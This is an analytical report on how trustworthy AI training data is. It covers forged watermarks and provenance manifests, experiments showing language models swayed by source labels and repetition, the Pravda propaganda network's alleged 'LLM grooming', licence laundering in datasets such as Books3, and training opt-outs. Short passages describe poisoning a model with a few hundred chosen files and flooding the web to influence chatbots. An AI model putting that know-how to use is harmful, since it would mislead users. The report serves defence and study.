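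False AI watermarks would cause the filter to remove genuine pictures. If 1% of the 80 million real photographs had an AI watermark because somebody had retouched them, the filter would discard 800,000. Recent, professionally edited photographs would probably be affected most. Somebody could also get a picture excluded by forging an AI watermark on it.

A false manifest that describes an AI image as a photograph does less harm if the developer uses marks only to exclude files, because most synthetic images have no mark and would pass the filter anyway. The risk grows if the developer skips other checks on files with a signed record of human origin. A forger could then use the signature to avoid those checks, and the results on poisoning suggest that a few hundred chosen files are sometimes enough to poison a model.

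Signing the finished dataset would not correct any of these errors. If the compiler had already collected a poisoned comment or a swapped photograph, the signature would protect it too. C2PA's guidance therefore goes too far in suggesting that a model trained with protected data and software can "make secure predictions".

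## Do models believe a text more because of the source it names?

They often do, if "believe" only means becoming more likely to give or choose an answer. In experiments, attaching a respected name to a statement usually has this effect. It is much less clear how much this effect explains real deception, where a false claim may succeed because it appears many times or because nothing else covers the subject.

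### Web addresses in training

Most developers train models on the text of web pages without telling the model where each page came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) instead placed each document's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the finished model would also work on text without them. Models that saw domains throughout training averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when the domains were missing, against 55.7% for models trained without domains.

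With the full method, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% after 160 billion tokens of text. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens, half as many again, to reach that score. Gao and colleagues found gains in models of up to 8 billion parameters, though they ran each experiment only once.

When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random string, the average score was again 56.7%. The strings had no meaning, but they still showed which documents came from the same site. Grouping therefore seems to matter more than what a name means, even a well-known one. A model might still learn which groups are useful from their contents, a possibility the researchers leave open.

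Later work also found that detailed grouping matters. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), only fine-grained metadata sped up training, while broad categories made no noticeable difference. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages that training with metadata made models worse at working out hidden features of a text from a short passage.

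There seems to be no published test of false addresses in training. Gao and colleagues used invented addresses only in prompts to trained models. One model got 60.9% of a commonsense test right when the address of a trivia site preceded the questions, compared with 53.6% when the address was that of the message board 4chan. This shows that an address can change a model's answers, but not that a false address in training makes a model absorb false claims.

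The two closest experiments had different results. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) describes an experiment that used random tags to mark which training texts were useful. The models then learned more from new texts with the "useful" tag. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on synthetic documents that contained false facts. Making the people and institutions in those documents look more or less credible had little effect. It mattered more that the documents agreed with one another and stated the false fact directly. A web address is more like the tag than like these credibility cues, because it always appears in the same place, so false addresses are worth testing directly.

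Models can learn to favour a source that has no reputation. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, trained three models to choose the better of two products from shops with made-up names. If one shop had offered the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop's product 70–75% of the time when both products were equally good.

### Conflicting answers from invented sources

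*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or product, and asked them to choose between the two answers. Each table could name a fictional government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user as its source. The study used 7,440 such conflicts and showed each in both orders, because models also tend to favour an answer based on its position.

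They measured preference as a change in probability:

SP = P(A | both sources shown) − P(A | no sources shown)

Suppose the tables give different opening years for a bridge, and a model gives the first year a probability of 55% when no sources are named. The researchers then attribute the first year to a government agency and the second to a social media user, and the probability rises to 70%. The source preference is the difference, 15 percentage points in the agency's favour. Subtracting the 55% accounts for how much the model already favoured that year.

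All 13 models preferred an answer with a source to one marked as having none. Overall, the models ranked government first, newspapers second and individuals last, and 11 of them placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. None of these sources existed, so the models were responding to the labels alone.

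Repetition reversed the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government source against social media posts that agreed with each other, and measured how far the preference moved from its level with a single post:

| How the agreeing posts appeared | Average change in preference, in points |
|---|---|
| Two tables, from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two tables, both from the same user | 30.0 |
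| One table that named both users | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media answer. One user who posted twice had almost as much influence as two users who agreed, so most of the effect came from seeing the table again. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

Schuster and colleagues then tried further training. They made a copy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, and trained it to minimise

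0.2 · D(p₁, q₁) + 0.8 · D(p₁, q₂)

Here p is the original model's answer probabilities and q is the copy's. The subscript shows whether the prompt contained each table once or repeated one of them, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The larger term trains the copy to answer as though the prompt contained the repeated table only once. The smaller term keeps the copy's other answers close to the original's.

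Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% in comparisons between a government source and an unattributed answer, and kept 72.5% of the original preference. The training had used only newspapers and individuals, so the effect extended to new types of source. But the researchers tested it on only one small model with short tables and do not know whether it would work on realistic documents. It also preserves the original ranking of sources, whether or not that ranking is deserved, so a forged government label would still have an advantage.

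### A famous name on a weak article

*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) used real outlets and also varied the quality of the article. Its benchmark, CueTrust, covers seven vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Liao and Cao made screenshots of news articles in two versions with the same facts, one citing named sources and public records and the other relying on anonymous sources and sensational wording. They then varied one cue at a time, such as the outlet's name or the byline.

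For each screenshot, they asked "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and calculated the log-odds of "yes" over "no". They fitted these scores to an equation:

score = β₀ + β₁ · cue + β₂ · content + error

The Source-Override Index is |β₁| / |β₂|, where β₁ is the coefficient for the cue and β₂ the coefficient for the content. The coefficients are comparable because the cue and the content are on a common scale. An index above 1 means that the cue moved the answer more than the quality of the sourcing did. For one model, the coefficient was 2.92 for the outlet's name and 1.62 for the content, an index of about 1.8.

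| Cue | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3-14B | LLaVA-OV-7B | SmolVLM-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet name | 3.44 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.64 | 1.34 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Domain | 1.93 | 1.49 | 0.24 | 1.33 | 3.13 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Byline | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Page layout | 0.37 | 0.28 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Authority cited in text | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

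The outlet's name outweighed the content in five models, and the domain did so in four. Bylines and appeals to authority in the text did not outweigh it in any model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a weak article from a well-regarded outlet scored 1.58 (an 83% probability of "yes"), while a well-sourced article from a poorly regarded outlet scored −1.00 (27%).

These figures probably overstate the problem, because the question asks about the news source. A careful person could call Reuters a credible source after reading one weak article from it. Liao and Cao found the outlet effect with all five wordings they tried, but its size varied. The model's ranking of the eight outlets also agreed fairly well with professional ratings, so its reliance on the name was often reasonable. But anyone can copy a masthead into a screenshot.

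Authority cited in the text doesn't always have a weak effect. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that a subject expert had chosen a particular wrong option. When a model had first answered correctly, it switched to that option 41.1% of the time, compared with only 12.5% when the sentence attributed the choice to "most people". The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and the prompt contained little else to go on, whereas CueTrust's models had a whole article to read.

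Source labels also affect which real articles and products models choose. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sets of three news articles about the same event, and swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models selected. In Song and colleagues' tests with live web search, models could choose between two items, one of which met one fewer of the user's requirements. When models selected only one item, they typically chose the worse one 68% of the time if it came from a site they preferred and the better one came from a site they tended to avoid. When the sites were swapped, the figure was 2%.

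### Can models tell which sites deserve trust?

A preference for certain sources is useful if the model can judge them well. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) compared five models' rankings of web domains by authority with PageRank, a score based on links from other important pages. The best rank correlation was about 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding text from the sites usually made the rankings worse when a model compared several sites at once, but it helped separate sites with nearly equal scores.

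The researchers also wrote 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and collected ten web pages for each. One model, Qwen3-14B, answered 58.3% correctly when it used all ten pages, 76.7% when it used only the page whose address it rated most authoritative, and 51.7% when it used only the most relevant page.

The gain may be much smaller elsewhere, because Yao and colleagues deliberately mixed strong and weak sources. In a preliminary test on another set of questions, *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that first having a model assess how trustworthy the documents were raised its score only from 85.03 to 85.19. PageRank also measures links, not accuracy. AuthorityBench did not test false addresses or domains that had changed owners, which a filter based on a site's old reputation would still accept.

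### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites mostly republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers while appearing independent of one another. The deception therefore relies more on the appearance of many separate publishers than on a famous name.

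In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Some commentators called this "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with material to influence language models.

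Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed that explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* after a small audit. Only 5% of the chatbots' answers contained false claims, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly to debunk them (Al Jazeera, *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*). The references were concentrated on subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered. The researchers blamed these "data voids", where a chatbot finds little credible material to use.

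The choice of questions could explain much of the difference between 33.5% and 5%. NewsGuard started from false claims the network was known to have spread. In *Talking points*, a separate investigation for the research group ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found that chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in almost a quarter of answers to prompts designed to elicit pro-Russian views, but in just over 10% of answers to neutral ones.

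Neither audit shows that the network changed what models learned in training. Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix that all the chatbots in the academic study could search the web and determined when to search. An answer could have come from a page the chatbot had just found. The chatbots NewsGuard tested sometimes cited the network's pages, which also suggests search.

The two explanations are compatible, as the website Riddle points out. A data void can explain why a chatbot used a page but not why somebody published it, and a propagandist may fill a void on purpose. The academic study's subtitle attributes the references to information gaps, "not manipulation", but a small audit cannot establish that.

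The source preferences that models show in laboratory tests explain little of this. Pravda's sites have little reputation to exploit, and where only one side has published anything, there is no more trusted source for a model to prefer. Repetition is a better candidate, and Schuster and colleagues link their result to NewsGuard's findings. But neither audit tested whether changing the number of copies changed the answers.

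A trusted site's name may matter more when the site repeats material from elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia contributors citing the network's sites as sources. A chatbot that reads such an article gets the network's claim under Wikipedia's name. DFRLab also found chatbots using the network's content without disclosing its links to Russia.

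### Checking the source, the copies and the claim

A pipeline should identify the source from something outside the text, such as the address the page came from or a signed manifest. If a screenshot shows the BBC's masthead, software can look for the article on the BBC's site. Khan and colleagues found that models often treat similar-looking names and addresses as the same source, which an impersonator could exploit. But verification doesn't catch a real publisher's mistakes, and it may disadvantage small publishers whose material is harder to check.

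Copies from one origin should count as one source. Schuster and colleagues' results suggest a simple way to do this, by showing the claim once and listing everyone who made it. This is harder with real articles because publishers rewrite and shorten what they copy. Software can also merge reports that are independent. Two reporters who confirm a fact independently provide better evidence than one, yet the models gave little extra weight to two users listed together in a single table. A pipeline should therefore remove duplicates and record how many independent origins a claim has.

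Checking the claim itself reduces the need to rely on a source's name. In one CueTrust test, an instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the override by 89%. But such instructions don't work reliably. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any outlet, with little effect. Song and colleagues told models that a shop's web address had no relation to its prices, with almost no effect. Stating the same price for both products worked better, and models chose the preferred shop's product 3 to 28 points less often, depending on the model.

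When the missing evidence doesn't exist, the model should answer that it cannot confirm the claim. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", but most models seldom chose it, although the two conflicting tables gave them no sound way to decide. Training a model to ignore sources would be a poor solution, because it might then reject genuine corrections too. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes tests that vary a source's provenance separately from how persuasively it is written, and count both justified and unjustified changes of answer.

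## Can licence labels on datasets and models be trusted?

A licence label is much better evidence of what an uploader entered in a form than of what anyone may legally do with the files. Many developers rely on these labels anyway. The images in GPIC, for example, were selected by licence tag. Licence terms can also disappear or change as people reuse data and models, which is called licence laundering even when it is unintentional.

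### What an uploader can grant

A licence is a copyright owner's permission to use a work on certain conditions. On Hugging Face, the uploader of a dataset or model can enter a licence name in the header of its description page, and the site displays that name as a label. The common types place different conditions on the next user:

- Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache-2.0, allow almost any use if copies keep the licence text and copyright notice.
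- Share-Alike licences, such as the one Wikipedia uses, require adaptations to carry the same terms.
- Non-commercial licences forbid commercial use.
- Machine-learning licences forbid particular uses, such as surveillance.

Without a licence, the owner keeps all rights by default.

Suppose a hobbyist puts the agency's Balakot photograph into a dataset and labels the dataset "MIT". The hobbyist can license the code that built the dataset, or any captions written for it, but the agency still owns the photograph, so the label gives nobody permission to copy it. A developer who copies the photograph needs the agency's consent or another legal basis, such as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without consent.

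### Books3

Books3 is a dataset of about 197,000 books from Bibliotik, a pirate library. The programmer Shawn Presser compiled it, and the research group EleutherAI included it in the Pile, a widely used training collection. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the_pile_books3* listed the licence as "mit", while TensorFlow's catalogue entry, *the_pile_books3*, listed "No known license". TensorFlow's was more accurate, because nobody who handled the dataset had the authors' permission to license their books.

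Developers trained several well-known models on Books3. Bloomberg confirmed that it had used the dataset to train the first version of BloombergGPT, according to a press investigation reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Gizmodo reported that in 2023 the Danish group Rights Alliance, whose members had published about 150 of the books, got the main download taken down. The takedown did not change models that had already been trained on the dataset. Hugging Face now marks Books3 as defunct because of reported copyright infringement.

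Court records connect Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement to Books3 more loosely than *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) does when it presents the settlement as the cost of Books3. Anthropic downloaded Books3 in early 2021, but the co-founder who did so knew the books were pirated, so the MIT label cannot have misled him. In the *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

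A month later, in the court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup let owners sue as a group over books from two other pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. He refused to certify a class for Books3. According to the law firm Benesch, the Books3 files were more often incomplete and had less metadata, which could have made titles and authors too difficult to identify.

A different judge approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. Under the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), it covers 482,460 listed works at about $3,000 each, before fees. Many authors in Books3 can still claim, because the libraries overlapped. An expert witness for Anthropic tested 82 popular titles and found at least 65 of them in each library. But among the pirated copies, the court found one book by Kirk Wallace Johnson, a plaintiff, only in Books3, so the class definition excludes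 it. Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

A developer who had honestly believed the MIT label would have been in a better position than Anthropic, but could still have been liable. US statutory damages run from $200 to $150,000 per work and depend partly on the infringer's state of mind, so an honest mistake may reduce them.

### The first large audit

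*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning language models. The team compared what each dataset's creators had stated with what GitHub, Hugging Face and the research catalogue Papers with Code displayed. Each site showed no licence for 69–72% of the datasets. After searching papers and project pages by hand, the team still found none for 31%.

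They also reported that Hugging Face's entry was too permissive for 27% of the datasets, but they counted a blank entry as more permissive than a non-commercial licence. Their table shows 288 datasets (15.5%) whose entry named a licence that was too permissive. For 122 of these, the label allowed commercial use although the creators had ruled it out. The audit counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, which some people dispute. Contributors had often mistaken the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

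Mahari and colleagues took the creators' own statements as correct. They noted that most creators seem to assume they alone own their datasets, although many had only compiled text that other people wrote. A label can therefore match the creator's wishes and still list permissions the creator has no right to grant. These findings are three years old, and the catalogues may have improved since.

### Three audits that measure different things

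Newer audits from Queen's University in Canada follow licences further, from datasets through models to the software applications that use them. All three come from the same team, and it is easy to mix up their figures:

| Audit | Sample behind the main result | What the team checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 362,424 links from a model to an application | Whether the two licences conflict | 35.5% conflict |
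| February 2026 | 1,015 datasets and 4,077 models with permissive labels | Whether the files include the full licence text | 96.5% of datasets and 95.8% of models lack it |
| July 2026 | 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application | Whether each step declares a licence, and whether its type survives | 62.3% of chains have a step with no declared licence |

**Conflicts.** For the first audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected the metadata of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub for code that uses the more popular models. The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on the paper's rules for what counts as a conflict. Under a set of rules from the European Commission, only 3.2% of the same links between models and code conflicted. Most of the difference probably comes from machine-learning licences, which the Commission's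 rules handle poorly. In 84.9% of the conflicts, a model with such a licence was used in an application with a permissive one.

Some of these may not be violations. An application's MIT label normally covers the developer's own code. If that code only downloads a model by name when it runs, the developer may not have redistributed the model, and the two can have different licences without any breach. The user must still obey the model's terms but could easily miss them.

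*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) started from 124,278 supply chains and kept the 28,724 in which the dataset, model and application all had permissive labels. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models included both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. The researchers suggest that this gap is partly due to the hosting sites, since GitHub projects customarily include a licence file, while Hugging Face treats the licence mainly as metadata.

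Missing licence text seems less serious to us than missing rights. An owner who labels a dataset "MIT" has made their intention fairly clear, even without attaching the text. But permissive licences require users to pass on the licence text and copyright notice, which they can't do if the owner never supplied them.

The third audit found at least one artifact with no declared licence in 144,631 of its 232,270 chains. Not all of these are laundering, because sometimes only the application lacks a licence. In 91,067 chains, or 39% of the total, a missing licence became a definite one further along. The audit also counted vague entries such as "other" as undeclared, which may overstate the problem.

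They then checked whether the dataset's type of licence reappeared on the application in the 87,639 chains with a declared licence at every step. Permissive terms reappeared in 95.1% of cases, but Share-Alike terms in only 4.7% (739 of 15,678 chains).

The 95.1% is weak evidence that developers take care to preserve permissive terms. In the September 2025 sample, about 91% of the licence labels on applications were permissive, so a developer who ignored the dataset's licence would still match a permissive one about nine times in ten. Only 0.5% of the application labels were Share-Alike. Because the 4.7% is higher, a few developers may be carrying those terms forward, but most seem to choose a label without regard to the data.

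Chains also overlap because many start from the same dataset. The Wikipedia dataset alone starts 4,849. The percentages are therefore shares of chains, and a few popular datasets strongly influence them.

### One model, 21 datasets

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 converts sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search for similar ones. Its label is Apache-2.0, and Jewitt and colleagues found 1,656 applications on GitHub that use it. Its publishers declare 21 training datasets:

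- Nine have no declared licence.
- Three have Share-Alike terms.
- The other nine have some other declared licence.

A developer who reads only the model's label would probably conclude that the whole product is free to reuse, but no declared permission supports that conclusion for the first nine datasets. For the three Share-Alike datasets, it depends on whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its data. If it does, the model should carry the same terms as the data and Apache-2.0 is the wrong label; otherwise, the publishers may be free to choose the model's licence.

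The label could therefore be correct for the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), even though it doesn't establish how the training texts were licensed. The practical risk also seems lower than for a chatbot, because this model outputs numbers rather than passages that might reproduce somebody's work.

### What a changed label can prove

The July audit covers only popular models whose publishers declare their training data. According to the February audit, 136,890 of the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, or 7.1%, declared theirs. Publishers who disclose their data might be more careful about licences, or their mistakes might be easier to find. The July audit's figures therefore cannot be assumed to hold for models with undisclosed data.

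A changed label does not prove infringement either. The publisher may have obtained separate permission, fair use may cover the training, or the dataset's terms may not bind the model. Jewitt and colleagues state that they do not determine whether a particular dataset's licence binds a particular model.

The audits record the label that a user would see, so they cannot distinguish a deliberate lie from a careless choice. The researchers suggest mostly innocent reasons for the drift towards permissive labels, including convenience, limited understanding of licences and the habits of open-source programmers. Even for Books3, where the source was plainly a pirate library, the tag alone is not enough to establish why someone chose it. Proving deliberate mislabelling would take evidence such as messages or testimony, which these audits did not collect.

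### US law on removing or falsifying licence information

Intent matters under section 1202 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It protects "copyright management information", which includes the author's name, the copyright notice and the terms for using a work. A licence can therefore qualify. The section contains two main prohibitions:

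- Section 1202(a) forbids knowingly providing or distributing false information with the intent to cause, assist or conceal infringement.
- Section 1202(b) forbids intentionally removing or altering the information without authority, or distributing it or the works knowing that someone has done so. The person must also know, or have reason to know, that this will cause, assist or conceal infringement.

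Someone who mistakes a code licence for a data licence would probably violate neither. An uploader who knowingly put a false licence on pirated books to help others copy them would face much more legal risk.

The main recent appeal ruling on AI concerns GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code. Programmers alleged that it sometimes reproduced their open-source code almost word for word without their names, copyright notices or licence terms. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that they faced enough risk of harm to sue, but rejected their claim under section 1202(b). Writing for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) reasoned that Copilot creates a new work that never contained this information, so it does not "remove or alter" information from an existing copy.

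The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, describes the lawsuit as an attempt to stretch a narrow rule. The court's reading does fit the words "remove or alter". For a programmer, though, the result is much the same whether someone deletes a credit or a model reproduces the code without it. Word-for-word output may still be ordinary copyright infringement, but the programmers' remaining complaint did not include that claim. The appeal did not cover their two breach-of-contract claims.

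The ruling also leaves open whether deleting notices from files while preparing them for training counts as removal, the question that matters most to people who build datasets. The programmers had a second theory, about the "input" side of the system, but the court declined to consider it because they had forfeited it. Deleting notices from training files is closer to the ordinary meaning of removal than generating new code is. In a separate case, a California judge dismissed a 3D artist's claim that Meta had removed such information from art used for training, but allowed the artist to try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. Other appeals courts do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

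### Which defences help?

Tracing licences upstream is slow, but it works fairly well when publishers name their sources. The manual search in 2023 reduced the share of datasets without a known licence from 69% on Hugging Face to 31%. Checking every dataset may not be necessary. In the July audit, a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the links where a model gained a definite licence that its dataset lacked. Carefully investigating a few widely used datasets and publishing the results could therefore help thousands of developers.

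Keeping the original licence text and copyright notice with each file takes very little effort, but even where a model came with both, only 121 of 2,104 linked applications (5.75%) preserved the notice. A developer should also record where the licence came from and whether it covers code, data or the model itself. These steps protect genuine terms from getting lost, but they also preserve a false MIT licence, as would a signed dataset record.

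Tools such as ModelGo and LicenseRec, a prototype built by Jewitt and colleagues, can check large numbers of licences for conflicts. LicenseRec could suggest at least one compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. A suggested licence is useful only if someone adopts it and the upstream labels are correct, so the researchers are too generous in describing these conflicts as fixed. A conflict checker would probably have passed Books3, because the dataset was labelled with the MIT licence, which conflicts with very little.

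Two standard formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can store the licences of a whole chain, but as of July no tool filled them in automatically. Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to display upstream licences beside each label and warn users about conflicts. That seems worth doing, because it would show the information to people who would never search for it.

Researchers disagree about what to do when no licence is found. Mahari and colleagues argue that a dataset without a licence carries no conditions, so developers can often treat it as available for commercial use, depending on the country and their tolerance for risk. Jewitt and colleagues start from the legal default that the owner keeps all rights. Assuming that rights are reserved is safer, particularly when the compiler of a dataset did not create its contents. Treating the data as available may be tolerable for a small research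 project whose developer has another legal basis for copying.

Whichever view a developer takes, the pipeline should store "unknown" as a separate value and never let a later step replace it with a default. Excluding every unknown dataset would have removed 69% of the 2023 sample if a developer relied on Hugging Face's labels, but 31% if they used the results of the manual search. A model's publisher can also keep the uncertainty visible by listing the unlicensed training datasets next to the model's own licence.

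## Can refusals of AI training be faked, ignored or misused?

Refusals of AI training can be faked, ignored or misused because an opt-out signal is usually a line of plain text that a website's software writes and a crawler can ignore. Researchers have documented crawlers that ignore these signals and others that give false names. False refusals are harder to study, since a refusal looks the same whether or not its author had the right to make it. Software companies also set many refusals by default, so even a genuine signal may not reflect a decision by the work's owner.

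### What a refusal looks like

| Format | Sample | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | `User-agent: GPTBot` and, on the next line, `Disallow: /` | A site or part of it |
| Content Signals | `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` | A site, through robots.txt |
| TDMRep | `tdm-reservation: 1` | A site or page |
| C2PA training and data-mining statement | `"cawg.ai_generative_training": {"use": "notAllowed"}` | One file |

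GPTBot is the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI, so the robots.txt sample is a request for OpenAI to stay away from the whole site. The other samples allow a crawler to fetch the content but state what its operator may do with it afterwards. Content Signals come from Cloudflare, a company whose network sits in front of many websites. TDMRep stands for TDM Reservation Protocol, where TDM is text and data mining, the European legal term for analysing large amounts of content by computer. The C2PA sample is one entry from a longer statement that a signer can add to a manifest. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes the landscape as fragmented, with C2PA and the picture industry's IPTC PLUS each using its own vocabulary.

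A site-level signal is easy to set, but it doesn't apply to copies on other sites. If a blog copies the Balakot photograph from a newspaper that refuses AI training, the copy falls under the blog's robots.txt, which may permit everything. A statement inside the file stays with the copy until a publishing system strips it. The two signals can also conflict, for instance when the agency refuses training in the file but the newspaper's site allows it.

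Nearly all opt-outs mainly use robots.txt. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, surveyed websites in five European countries and found that crawler rules and Content Signals were the main mechanism for more than 93% of opt-outs in each. TDMRep, which was designed for opt-outs, was the main mechanism for at most 1.73%. The survey did not examine statements inside image files.

### Why a line of text has legal weight in the EU

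Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use "in an appropriate manner". The directive gives machine-readable means as an example for online content. If a reservation is valid, a developer needs permission to mine the work. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

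Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for such models have also promised to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). They will follow other formats if standards bodies adopt them or an EU process identifies them as appropriate.

The law is less settled on what counts as a valid refusal. Lawenda notes that Poland requires a machine-readable format together with metadata, while Slovakia's text sets no requirement of form. Courts have differed too:

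- In a dispute over a search engine's indexing of a website, an appeal court in Budapest accepted that an objection in robots.txt is machine-readable.
- The District Court of Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers.
- A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that a notice in ordinary language might be machine-readable. The appeal court called the question disputed, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice had not ruled by October 2026.

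The Hamburg question matters most for large publishers, which often put restrictions in their terms of service. In *terms.txt*, Chowdhury (2026) cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues, who found that such terms covered 45% of C4, a widely used training dataset, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt. Such restrictions are rare among ordinary sites. Lawenda estimates that no more than 0.092% of reachable sites in any of the five countries have an AI or data-mining opt-out on their terms pages.

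### Who writes the refusals?

In October 2026 Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl's records. About 3.4 million sites responded, and 45,837 of them had an opt-out. The share ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda then compared the files with templates from e-commerce platforms and hosting companies to see who had written them. These companies' defaults accounted for 78% of Czech opt-outs, 71% of Slovak ones and 15–20% in the other three countries.

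Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs come from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Its default settings allow search and refuse AI training. In archived copies of 25 shops, the refusal appeared on 23 between captures in August and September 2026, which suggests Shoptet switched it on everywhere at about the same time. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

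Few site owners change their platform's default setting. Refusals appear on 60–95% of a platform's sites when they are on by default, but on at most 2.1% when owners must switch them on. A shop on a platform that doesn't refuse by default therefore stays open to AI crawlers, usually without its owner having made a choice.

Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". It makes the signal hard to interpret, because the EU rule refers to a reservation by the rights holder. Shoptet's customers may own their product descriptions but probably don't own the manufacturers' photographs beside them. In the Balakot example, the newspaper controls robots.txt, the agency supplies the picture and the photographer may own the copyright.

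An intermediary's refusal can still count. In the same Hamburg case, an image agency was a licensee under a contract, and the appeal court attributed its reservation to the photographer. It remains unclear whether a platform's default setting also counts as the rights holder's decision. Honouring the default seems the better course for a developer, who cannot tell from the file whether the owner agreed with it or never noticed it.

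Common Crawl's records also miss many refusals, because the project doesn't visit sites that block its crawler, CCBot. Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the full Slovak registry and found an opt-out rate of 4.30%, compared with 2.94% for the Slovak sites on the Common Crawl list, so the list missed about a third of the refusals. Network-level blocking by companies such as Cloudflare doesn't appear in the files Lawenda collected, so the influence of intermediaries is probably larger than the survey shows.

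### Do crawlers obey?

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied 130 crawlers that visited 36 university websites over 40 days in early 2025. They tried three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt on one busy site, for two weeks each. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Crawlers that collect data for search-engine marketing obeyed best, conventional search engines were among the worst, and AI assistants and AI data scrapers came in between. Crawlers for AI search rarely checked the file.

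These results are grouped by category, which can hide differences between companies. An earlier small study, summarised by Kim and colleagues, found that six of seven AI crawlers had promised to obey robots.txt and did. The seventh, ByteDance's Bytespider, had made no such promise and did not obey. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) conclude from the two studies that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the rules as written. So the best-known training crawlers seem to be a smaller problem than the rest of the traffic, at least as of 2025.

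A refusal can also fail when every crawler obeys it:

- **It names too few crawlers.** Among sites in Lawenda's survey that opted out with crawler rules, 20–42% named the crawlers of only one company. Between 47% and 82%, depending on the country, did not block CCBot, so developers who train on Common Crawl could still receive their pages.
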